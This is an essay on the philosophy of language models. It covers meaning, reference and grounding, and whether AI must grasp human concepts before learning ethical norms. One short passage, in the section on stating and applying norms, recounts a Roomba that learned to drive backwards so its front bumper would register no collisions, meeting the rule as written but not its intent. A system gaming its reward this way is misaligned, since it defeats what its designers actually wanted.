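A model could learn to infer "fox" and "female" from "vixen" by predicting text. In a story that begins with a vixen crossing a road, the writer may later call her "the fox" but is unlikely to call her "the heron". The writer will usually refer to her as "she", and if she has cubs, she may nurse them. Other texts contrast vixens with dog foxes, which are male, and dictionaries define a vixen as a female fox. To predict all of this well, a model has to treat "vixen" much like "fox" in most contexts and like "female" where sex matters.

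This wouldn't give the model the whole role, at least as Harman describes it, because he includes perception and relations to things in the world, such as recognising a vixen in a field. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise concludes that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world. Conceptual role semantics therefore gives good reason to think text can teach part of a word's meaning, but most versions don't imply that text can teach all of it.

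### Frequent inferences and right ones

Writers also associate vixens with red fur, with cunning and with bad-tempered women. A model that learned only which words go together would be as likely to infer that a vixen is cunning as that she is female. Learning to predict text can teach a model the difference between these inferences to some extent. A writer may mention a white vixen or a stupid one without comment, whereas a "male vixen" is likely to prompt a correction or a joke. A model has to learn which exceptions people find normal in order to predict what they write next.

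Common mistakes are harder to deal with. Block mentions the gambler's fallacy, which leads people to believe, for example, that black is due after a long run of red at roulette. Text contains both the fallacy and explanations of why it is wrong. A model trained to predict text has to learn both, since it may need to continue a gambler's monologue or a statistics textbook. Nothing in the prediction task makes one of them the right way to reason.

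Conceptual role semantics has the same problem with people. Block gives the example, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, of someone who says that 57 + 65 is 5. That person may have made a mistake, or may use "+" for an unusual function that gives 5 in this one case, and it is hard to find anything in the person's habits that settles which. Some philosophers try to explain meaning by the inferences people are disposed to make, and others by those they ought to make. If the second group is right, a model needs some standard of correctness as well as habits. Developers provide something like this standard when they reward right answers in later training, but then the model is no longer learning from text alone.

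Models can also make a common inference when a different one is correct, as when they named an invented law of decay but calculated with the ordinary formula. Such errors suggest that the role of decay in the models' inferences was tied too closely to the usual formula, but they don't show that the models had no concept of decay.

### An octopus with a library

The octopus learned only from messages between two people, who had little reason to explain what a coconut was. Language models learn from encyclopedias, instructions for making tools, and novels that describe what characters want and why they say what they do. An octopus that had read such texts might well be able to tell A how to make a spear.

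Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. This doesn't strictly refute the argument, which applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from pictures or from signs of whether communication succeeded. Developers now train models on images, on people's ratings of answers and on programs that a computer has run, so the argument doesn't rule out understanding in most of the AI systems people use today.

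Bender and Koller say that more text would not help a system learn meaning if it learns only from text. They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment, which has no access to meaning, would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument overlooks the possibility of learning a general rule from text, as Llama did when it continued patterns made of arbitrary words.

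A stronger point in their favour is that even with the library, the octopus might not be able to pick out a coconut on a beach, because it would know the words in the description only through other words. Whether a model's words can still refer to coconuts is a separate question.

The library wouldn't give the octopus any purposes of its own either. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates this dispute to a traditional distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, and speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate with it. An octopus that had read enough might learn what people usually want when they say "Open the window!" without wanting anything itself. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering a speaker's intent, so learning this would count as at least some understanding by their definition.

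### The machine that looks up its replies

Bender and Koller are right, however, that good answers don't prove understanding. The classic example is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine discussed earlier. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) considers every conversation that people could type in an hour. The number is finite because English has a finite number of words. A huge team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly and stores them on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each new sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and again types the next line.

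The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its clever remarks come from its programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block rejects the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, and concludes that how a system produces its responses also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

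Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also helps clarify what conceptual role semantics requires. Harman points out that people use most sentences no more than once, so a sentence has no regular use of its own and gets its meaning from its words, which people reuse in different combinations. Block's machine stores whole conversations and has no component that does the same job whenever "vixen" comes up. The word therefore has no role in the machine's processing, even though the machine always uses it correctly.

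No language model could work entirely this way. If the other person chose from just a thousand possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the machine would need to cover $10^{90}$ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model that converses well must reuse what it has learned, though it could still rely on a large collection of narrow rules. Researchers have found some internal representations that are reusable in the way the theory requires, such as Llama's representation of opposites, but they have looked for a representation of "next" and not found one.

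### Does a model's "and" mean anything?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) responds directly to Piantadosi and Hill and maintains that even the word "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it. "And" should be the word that best suits their view. It doesn't refer to anything in the world, so a model's lack of contact with the world shouldn't matter, and logic textbooks state its role in a few rules.

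One defense of this position is that the rules for "and" apply to thoughts that can be true or false. If the other words in a model's sentences mean nothing, its "and" has no such thoughts to join. But the paper notes that some philosophers might prefer rules that apply to grammatical sentences, whatever those sentences mean. Under such rules, a model's "and" could have the right role even if none of the model's other words referred to anything.

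*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes Ellie Pavlick's 2023 argument that the dispute is ultimately empirical and that researchers should study whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. To study the word "and", for example, they could test whether a model that accepts a combined statement about an unfamiliar subject also accepts each part, and whether it uses the same internal mechanism each time. Such a test wouldn't persuade Searle, who held that no program is enough for understanding, but it could show whether a model has learned the word's role or only some of the sentences in which people use it.

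## Can a model's words refer to things in the world?

Being able to reason with "and" may be enough to know what it means, but "elm" also refers to certain trees. When a language model writes that elms once lined many American streets, a reader takes the word to refer to those trees. The dispute is about whether the model's word does refer to them or only seems to because a person is reading it.

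In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of characters with other strings, and looking those up only leads to more strings.

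Harnad was writing about programs that handle symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would help. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face the same problem in a new form. A model represents "elm" as a vector, a list of numbers that it learned from the words around "elm". Because those numbers come from words, they seem no more connected to actual trees than a dictionary entry is.

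### Why inferences don't pick out a tree

According to conceptual role semantics, a model could learn much of what "elm" means by learning which inferences people draw from it. But people can draw the same inferences from a word even when it refers to different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water", yet the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

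A smaller example shows the same thing. Suppose a model places "elm" and "beech" close together and "pine" equally far from both. This arrangement matches the three trees, in the sense that there is a mapping $f$ from words to things for which

$$\text{near}(a, b) \iff \text{similar}(f(a), f(b))$$

But the match is just as good if "elm" maps to beeches and "beech" to elms. The words could also map to three towns, two of them near each other. Adding more words, such as "toothed leaf" and "smooth bark", rules out some of these mappings, but the new words must also be connected to something. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something outside the network of words must determine which mapping is right.

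### Colours and directions learned from text

If text preserves the layout of a domain, linking a few words to the world might be enough to fix what the others refer to. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether text preserves the layout of colours in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They took the 18 most common colour words from data in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. They located each word in a standard colour space, where distance corresponds to how different two colours look, and compared this layout with the words' vectors in three models trained on text.

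The layouts matched modestly. BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two layouts give the same ranking of all colour pairs by similarity. At that score, BERT's layout would match human vision on which of two pairs of colours is more alike roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

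BERT captures the layout better than simple word statistics do, but its advantage in Abdou and colleagues' results seems smaller than the marked one they describe. An older method that gives each word one fixed vector scored 0.23 on the same scale. In a second test, they trained a simple formula to predict a colour's position from the vectors. BERT's vectors explained up to 76% of the variation beyond what the formula achieved with shuffled colours, and plain counts of which words occur near each other explained 70% to 72%. Much of the layout of colour is therefore present in which words people use together. Word statistics also capture some geography. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) describes an early word-counting method that reproduced a map of US cities.

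According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick (2022) drew small grids out of text characters and showed GPT-3 how a few direction words applied to positions in them. GPT-3 could then apply direction words it hadn't been shown, even in rotated grids, where the usual layout would have misled it. Smaller models couldn't. GPT-3 also did well at giving the numerical codes for new colours after seeing the codes for others. The examples connected some words to positions, and GPT-3 used its knowledge of how the words relate to apply the others. But the grids and colour codes were themselves text, so the experiment doesn't show that the words were connected to anything a person could see or walk towards.

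These early results came from old models, but later work found similar layouts in larger ones. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2. Another group compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images and found that their representations had similar layouts, and that the similarity increased with model size.

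Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts such findings but warns that correspondences between a model and the world are easy to find. One may be a coincidence, or it may exist only because the model tracks patterns of word use that happen to resemble the world. The success of simple word counts makes the second explanation a serious possibility for colour. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) extends that explanation to language models generally, holding that they learn how people describe the world but have no access to the world itself.

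Williams thinks a correspondence between a system's internal states and the world helps make those states representations only if the system uses the correspondence and succeeds because of it. For example, a rat has cells that respond to particular places, with stronger connections between cells for neighbouring places. According to some models of route-planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, it reaches the goal because the connections accurately reflect how the places are laid out. Williams thinks text-trained models might meet this standard for things in the world, but this is hard to show because their tasks seem to involve only text.

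### Inheriting reference from other speakers

On another view, looking for the right internal structure is a mistake, because people's words can refer without it. Putnam supposed that most English speakers know nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches. Yet if such a speaker points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches. The word gets its reference from the history of its use and from the experts ordinary speakers defer to.

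Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt it with a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved that, so Luke's only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people to Peano.

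The same could hold for a model's "elm". Its training text came from people whose use of the word traces back to actual elms. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this undercuts at least the version of the octopus argument on which form alone can't give a word its reference. The words the model receives have a history, which can fix their reference even if the model has no access to it. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the letters "elm" in the sand would produce the same shape without that history.

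This leaves open whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. Belonging may require an intention, perhaps quite implicit, to use the word as others use it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that models have no such intention because developers train them throughout to predict tokens, so the most a model could intend is to predict the next token. But this infers too much from the training goal. By the same reasoning, people could intend only to reproduce, since natural selection shaped them for that. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open, and warn against requiring more of models than of young children, who use words successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

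Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that a model's "elm" could refer derivatively, even if the model belonged to no community and intended nothing. When a program merely copies passages from its training text, its words refer in this way because each copy goes back to an original that someone wrote.

A model's output would also refer to elms about as easily as a photocopy of a botanist's notes does. This is a good reason to accept that the words on the screen are about elms, but also to avoid concluding much about the model from that fact.

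### Giving an internal state a job

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything inside the model is about elms. They draw on theories of how brain states represent things, in which representation depends partly on information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a brain state can carry information about dogs because dogs cause it.

But causes alone don't determine what a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that a blow to the head might cause the same state, though the state doesn't mean a blow to the head. A theory also has to explain how a representation can be wrong. Many philosophers therefore appeal to the history that gave the state its function. Some neurons in the visual system exist because their response to edges helped our ancestors. When one of them fires without an edge, it fails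 to perform its function and so misrepresents the scene.

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), therefore sets two conditions for reference. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A model's state for "elm" plausibly meets the first condition indirectly, because elms affected people, people wrote about them, and the writing shaped the model. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on a similar chain.

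Plain text prediction and training on feedback differ on the second condition. Suppose a writer who confuses the two trees says that elms have smooth grey bark. A model learning to predict this passage does best by predicting the mistake, because its predictions are scored against what the writer wrote. Now suppose that developers train the model further on ratings from people who prefer true answers. When a user asks about elm bark, the raters score "rough and furrowed" above "smooth". Internal states that help the model get elms right survive this training because they carry information about elms. If the model later says "smooth", it has failed by a standard that depends on trees as well as text.

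Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to keep track of the board because this improves its predictions. The same reasoning seems to apply beyond games, since keeping track of facts about elms also helps predict much of what people write about them. The only difference may be that text about elms contains many more errors than a list of legal moves.

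*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes the argument, holding that the states of a model trained on text alone represent which words occur together, and that further training makes them represent human beliefs rather than the world. Raters reward what they think is true, so if they all believed that elms have smooth bark, training would favour "smooth".

This is a real difficulty, but the objection may apply too broadly. A pupil who learns about elms from a teacher also gets credit for agreeing with the teacher, and nobody concludes that the pupil's thoughts are about the teacher's beliefs. The objection is stronger for a model, because the pupil can also go outside and look at elms. It is weaker when a computer checks the answers, as in the training of reasoning models on mathematics and programming, because the reward then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. However, that kind of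 training doesn't help show that a model's word "elm" refers to elms.

Making reference depend on history also has the odd consequence that two identical models can differ in what their states are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary being who is physically identical to an ordinary person but has no past. In the same way, randomly chosen parameters might happen to match those of a trained model exactly. Only the trained model would then have states about elms, even though both would give the same answers about them. Anyone who finds this absurd will want a theory in which reference depends more on what a system can do now.

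### What images and actions add

Harnad thought that some symbols must get their meaning from perception and action. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which he co-wrote, treats this grounding as the ability to pick out the things that words refer to. Only some words need it, since someone who can pick out trees, leaves and bark could learn "elm" from a definition. The paper examines how large such a starting vocabulary has to be. A model trained only on text has no starting vocabulary, but one that could tell photographs of elms from photographs of beeches would be better at picking out elms than the speakers Putnam described.

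The three views therefore disagree about what further training adds.

| Training | Reference inherited from speakers | Reference from a state's function | Reference from perception or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | May be enough | Perhaps in narrow domains | Adds nothing |
| Human feedback | May make the model more of a participant | Adds a standard of truth | Adds nothing |
| Images | Not needed | Depends on what training rewards | Adds some ability to pick things out |
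| Results of actions | Not needed | Adds a standard set by the world | Adds the most |

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that adding images is enough for a model's words to refer to things. They imagine recording everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and training a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "elm" with many sights and sounds, but it would still only be predicting recordings. They conclude the same about CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, because they see nothing in its training that would give its states a function concerning the world.

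That seems too strict by their own standard. If an internal state can acquire the function of tracking the board because this helps predict moves, then a state could also acquire the function of detecting elms in photographs because this helps match captions. Their argument works against the idea that connecting words to images automatically connects them to the world, but it is weaker against Harnad's later formulation, since being able to pick out an elm is more than having one internal state linked to another.

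Giving a language model a robot body doesn't by itself show that its words refer to things in the world either. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software carries them out. The language model doesn't learn from the robot's success or failure in bringing the apple, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. They contrast SayCan with an agent in a virtual room that was rewarded during training for choosing the right object. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and then had to pick up a dax after everything had moved.

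Robots now learn in a comparable way. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language and the robot's own movements. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help produce the intended change in the world. If such a robot learned to prune elms and leave beeches alone, there would be good reason on all three views to think that its word "elm" refers to elms.

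### Reference without understanding

Referring to a thing doesn't require having experienced it. People born blind talk about red things and, as Xu and colleagues noted, represent colours much as sighted people do. This is compatible with Harnad's view, because touch, hearing and movement have grounded many of a blind person's other words.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine an extreme case in which a man named Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to converse and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that his words refer, and they think a model's words could refer for the same reason. But readers may agree because they assume Izzy has a human mind with its own wishes, such as wanting to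 get out. The example doesn't show that they would or should say the same of a model without that assumption.

Even if a model's "elm" does refer to elms, it isn't clear what this tells us about understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what we gain by showing that models' words refer if this isn't evidence that models understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference isn't sufficient evidence, since a neuron can represent an edge without understanding edges, but they think understanding may require it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that it doesn't, because a system could understand without having states that are about the world.

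A model's word could also refer to something without the model having a humanlike concept of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have internal states that are about the world but categorize it in ways people don't. A model's word "elm" could refer to elms because its users and the writers of its training text use it that way, even if the internal state behind the word tracked large street trees that people describe as diseased. The difference would show only when someone asked about, say, a healthy elm in a forest.

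## Must an AI system grasp human concepts before it can learn ethical norms?

In the 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell called a grasp of humanlike concepts "an essential first step toward teaching machines ethical concepts". A model whose concept of an elm differs slightly from people's will occasionally misidentify a tree, but mistakes about what counts as harm or dishonesty could matter far more.

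Mitchell's example is truthfulness. People want AI systems to tell the truth, but sometimes to withhold it to protect someone's privacy, avoid an insult or keep someone safe. An assistant that knows a woman's new address shouldn't give it to the man she moved to escape. She thinks there are countless exceptions like this, many hard to put into words, so developers can't write them all down.

Her argument can be set out in steps, although she doesn't do so herself:

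1. Following an ethical norm requires recognising which cases it covers and when something else outweighs it.
2. People recognise these cases with concepts, such as privacy and danger, that they stretch to fit new situations.
3. A system without humanlike versions of these concepts would sort the cases differently.
4. Therefore, a system must grasp humanlike concepts before it can learn ethical norms.

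The premises imply at most that a system can't have ethical norms without human concepts. They don't show that the concepts must come first, since a system might acquire both together. Learning a norm could also mean being able to state it, apply it to new cases, infer it from what people do, or be moved to act on it, and the argument is much stronger for some of these meanings than for others.

Some researchers think that language models already have the grasp of human concepts that Mitchell says they need. Pock, Ye and Moore, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, offer a theory of meaning that covers more than humans and apply it to language models. If they are right, language models already meet Mitchell's requirement, but she could still be right that learning ethical norms requires it.

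### Stating a norm and applying it

A model can state a norm with very little understanding of it. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme that it then failed to follow, and a model could likewise produce "Do not lie" and the usual exceptions by repeating what it has read. If learning a norm required only the ability to state it, Mitchell's claim would be false.

Applying a norm to new cases is much harder. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, and says the car's software didn't understand the concept of crossing a street outside a crosswalk. A rule against hitting pedestrians does little good if the system's concept of a pedestrian excludes some people in the road.

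Even people who have a moral concept can find it hard to apply. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes Anna, a journalist about to travel to a dangerous area who doesn't want to worry her family. She wonders whether dodging their questions would be lying. She may know exactly how her family would react and still be unsure, because her question is about what counts as a lie. Sliwa compares learning to apply a moral concept to learning to read X-rays, which takes practice on many examples.

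One objection is that an AI system can follow narrow rules with little understanding. A program can keep an assistant from emailing credit card numbers by blocking any message that contains a number in the right format, without any concept of privacy or theft. But even narrow rules can fail in surprising ways. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards, which followed the rule as written but not the programmer's intention.

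Another objection is that a system with different concepts might still pick out the same cases. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The linguist's evidence fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as the word's meaning. A system that thought in terms of undetached rabbit parts could obey "Don't hurt rabbits". Unless it also counted differently from people, though, it might go wrong with "Give each child one rabbit", since one rabbit has many parts.

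So a system can apply a norm without humanlike concepts if it sorts cases as people would, including cases that nobody has tested. A system whose concepts differ from people's is less likely to do this, just as unintended rules often failed on new grids in the grid puzzles. Mitchell's claim therefore seems right in practice for norms as open-ended as truthfulness, though a system may need only the concepts relevant to the norm.

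### Inferring values from what people do

Developers could have a system infer people's values from their behavior instead of writing norms down. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions earn the most reward, while in the inverse version it watches someone act and infers which rewards would explain the actions. For example, a system that sees someone avoid spinach at home can predict that the person will avoid it in a restaurant. According to Mitchell, many alignment researchers consider this the most promising approach, but she doubts that it can handle ideas that depend on context as much as kindness does.

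*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how inferring what people want from their behavior fails when the observer and the person see a situation differently. For example, someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes they know what it is might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

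To make this precise, let $\zeta$ be the actions the observer has seen and $R$ a possible set of rewards, which stand in for the person's values. The observer uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

$$P(\zeta \mid R) = \prod_{t} \pi_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $T$ describes how the world works, meaning what each action leads to. The term $\pi_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that someone who has values $R$ and plans according to $T$ takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The standard method assumes that the person plans according to the true $T$. Rane and colleagues replace it with $\tilde{T}$, the world as the person takes it to be, and have the observer infer both unknowns together:

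$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_{t} \pi_{(R,\tilde{T})}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so a combination of values and beliefs becomes more probable if it explains the person's actions well.

In their example, Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a family-run bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through a building. The building is unlocked, but if she thinks it is locked, she will go to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will then conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

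An example with invented numbers shows how the joint inference avoids this mistake. Suppose the observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods. The bakery is on the street in the first and in a courtyard behind an unlocked building in the other two. Alice goes to the bakery in the first neighbourhood and to the fast-food restaurant in the others. Assume that she chooses her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

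| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard observer considers only the first two rows and concludes, with 90% confidence, that Alice prefers fast food. The joint observer, which starts by giving all four rows equal weight, concludes with 83% confidence that she prefers the bakery. Without the first neighbourhood, both would wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food, but the joint observer would be only 64% sure, compared with 99% for the standard observer.

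### What the simulations and the human study show

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in simulated mazes with a pink and a yellow goal. Each maze contained large blocks with openings, called notches, that some simulated people used and others treated as solid. When the simulated person used the notches, the two methods did equally well. When the person preferred the pink goal but treated the notches as solid, they reached it in only one maze out of three. The standard method then inferred with high confidence that they preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

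The paper also gives a formula for how much the mistake could cost. It compares two policies, or ways of choosing actions, one learned with the person's view of the world taken into account and one learned without it. On the real task, their values can differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma \cdot |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

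where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and the last factor measures the biggest difference between the real world and the person's view of it. Rane and colleagues take this to show that the risk grows rapidly as these quantities increase. But it is only an upper limit, and in cases like Alice's it says very little. When someone thinks an open door is locked, the last factor has its maximum value of 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the formula allows a difference of 180, although no two policies could then differ by more than 20. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

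The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker realised that the notches were passable. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred a preference for pink, and in the other three cases at least 98% were right. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but these correlations come from only four cases. The instructions told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches and think a goal was out of reach, so the study shows that people can reason about how someone else sees a situation, but not that they do so unprompted.

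The results support a weaker claim than the paper's title. The joint observer understood the walker because it could represent how the walker saw the maze, even though it knew more about the maze and didn't see it that way itself. To infer values from behaviour, then, a system must be able to represent the concepts people use, but it doesn't have to use them as its own. This is still demanding. The researchers told the observer in advance that people might overlook the notches, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features.

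Overlooking an opening is also closer to missing a fact than to lacking a concept. Rane, Bruna and colleagues give a better example of a conceptual difference in *Concept Alignment*. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a wide glass and a narrow one think that the narrow glass holds more, because the juice stands higher in it. A child who wants equal shares might ask for the same height of juice in both glasses. An observer who assumed that the child understood volume would conclude that the child wanted one person to get more. The two could disagree about whether a division was fair even if both thought that fairness meant equal shares.

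### Generalising from a few judgments

A system can also learn values from feedback on its own actions. It then needs to know which other actions each piece of feedback applies to. If someone scolds a robot for stealing candy, it should learn to avoid stealing other things too, not just to avoid candy.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether humanlike judgments of similarity help with this. In one of their models, the system predicts people's scores for new actions, $\hat{y}_g$, from the scores it has seen, $y_p$:

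$$\hat{y}_g = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y_p$$

$K_*$ contains the similarity of each new action to each known one, and $K$ contains the similarities among the known actions. If the known actions have nothing in common, the prediction is the sum of their scores weighted by their similarity to the new action. Suppose that stealing candy scores 10 out of 100 and buying a magazine scores 90, and the system has to predict the score for shoplifting a magazine. If the similarities to the two are 0.9 and 0.1, as a person might judge, the prediction is 18. If the system judges similarity by topic and uses 0.2 and 0.8, the prediction is 74, and the system will probably shoplift.

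Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, and also judged how similar the actions were. The researchers then built simple learning agents, each using the similarities from a different language model. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and received the human rating of the action it chose as a reward. It practised on 25 of the actions, and the researchers tested it on the other 25. The table shows the correlation between an agent's performance and how humanlike its similarities were.

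| Scale | Average rating of choices on new actions | Number of low-rated choices during practice |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.18 |

Agents with more humanlike similarities generalised better on every scale except how difficult an action is, which probably depends on the person. The researchers also moved each language model's similarities gradually towards the human ones, and every model's performance improved. This makes it less likely that the best models generalised better only because they were better at everything.

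The results are weaker on safety. Wynn and colleagues say that humanlike representations help a system avoid doing harm while it learns values. But for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the agents with more humanlike similarities made slightly more low-rated choices during practice. People may also have judged some actions to be similar partly because both were wrong. If so, the similarities already contained some of the moral knowledge the agents were supposed to learn.

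Wynn and colleagues describe humanlike representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)", and their results don't show that such representations are necessary. They also had nine chat models choose actions directly. These models made almost no immoral choices, and their performance correlated only weakly (0.1) with how humanlike their similarities were. The researchers suspect that the task was too easy because developers had already trained the models on human preferences.

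### Must the concepts come first, and whose concepts?

Children don't seem to finish learning concepts before they start learning norms. A child learns what "fair" means largely through arguments about who got more and what should happen next. In Susan Carey's theory, as Rane, Bruna and colleagues describe it, children first use a word as a placeholder and gradually fill in its meaning. Sliwa doubts there is a sharp line between learning to apply a norm and coming to accept it. One of Sliwa's examples is a schoolgirl who isn't sure whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. When someone she trusts tells her it is bullying, she learns something about the concept and also that she should step in.

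This is a good objection to the idea that concepts must come first, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn norms without concepts. The child still needs some to start with, such as "more" and "mine". Mitchell could reply that machines must acquire these ordinary concepts before anyone can teach them fairness, even if the ethical concepts and the norms then develop together. That version of her claim seems more plausible, and it is close to her suggestion in the same column that an intelligent system's goals would have to develop through a social and cultural upbringing.

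Another problem is that concepts differ between human cultures. In a talk on *Alignment and Interpretability*, the researcher Been Kim gives the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment that is more than liking but less than love, is never romantic, and takes time to grow. Kim says that explaining it properly would require explaining a lot about Korean culture. A system could have thoroughly humanlike concepts by the standards of another country and still misunderstand what members of a Korean family expect of one another. Wynn and colleagues took their ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and they warn that the results don't represent everyone.

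The usual methods of teaching values to AI systems can hide these differences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, which Ahmed and colleagues say risks reducing complex, culturally specific concepts to a choice between two options. For example, if people from two cultures prefer the same answer for different reasons, the data won't show those reasons.

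The precondition argument can still hold despite this objection if the relevant concepts are those of the people whose norms the system is meant to follow. The system would then need to represent several sets of concepts and know when each applies. As with Alice, it wouldn't have to adopt any of them as its own. But understanding these concepts wouldn't settle which people's norms the system should follow when they conflict, so someone would still have to decide that.

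### Grasping the reasons

People can know that something is wrong without understanding why. The philosopher Alison Hills made this distinction central to her account of moral knowledge in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In an example of hers that Sliwa discusses, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills thinks something is missing here, and that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so.

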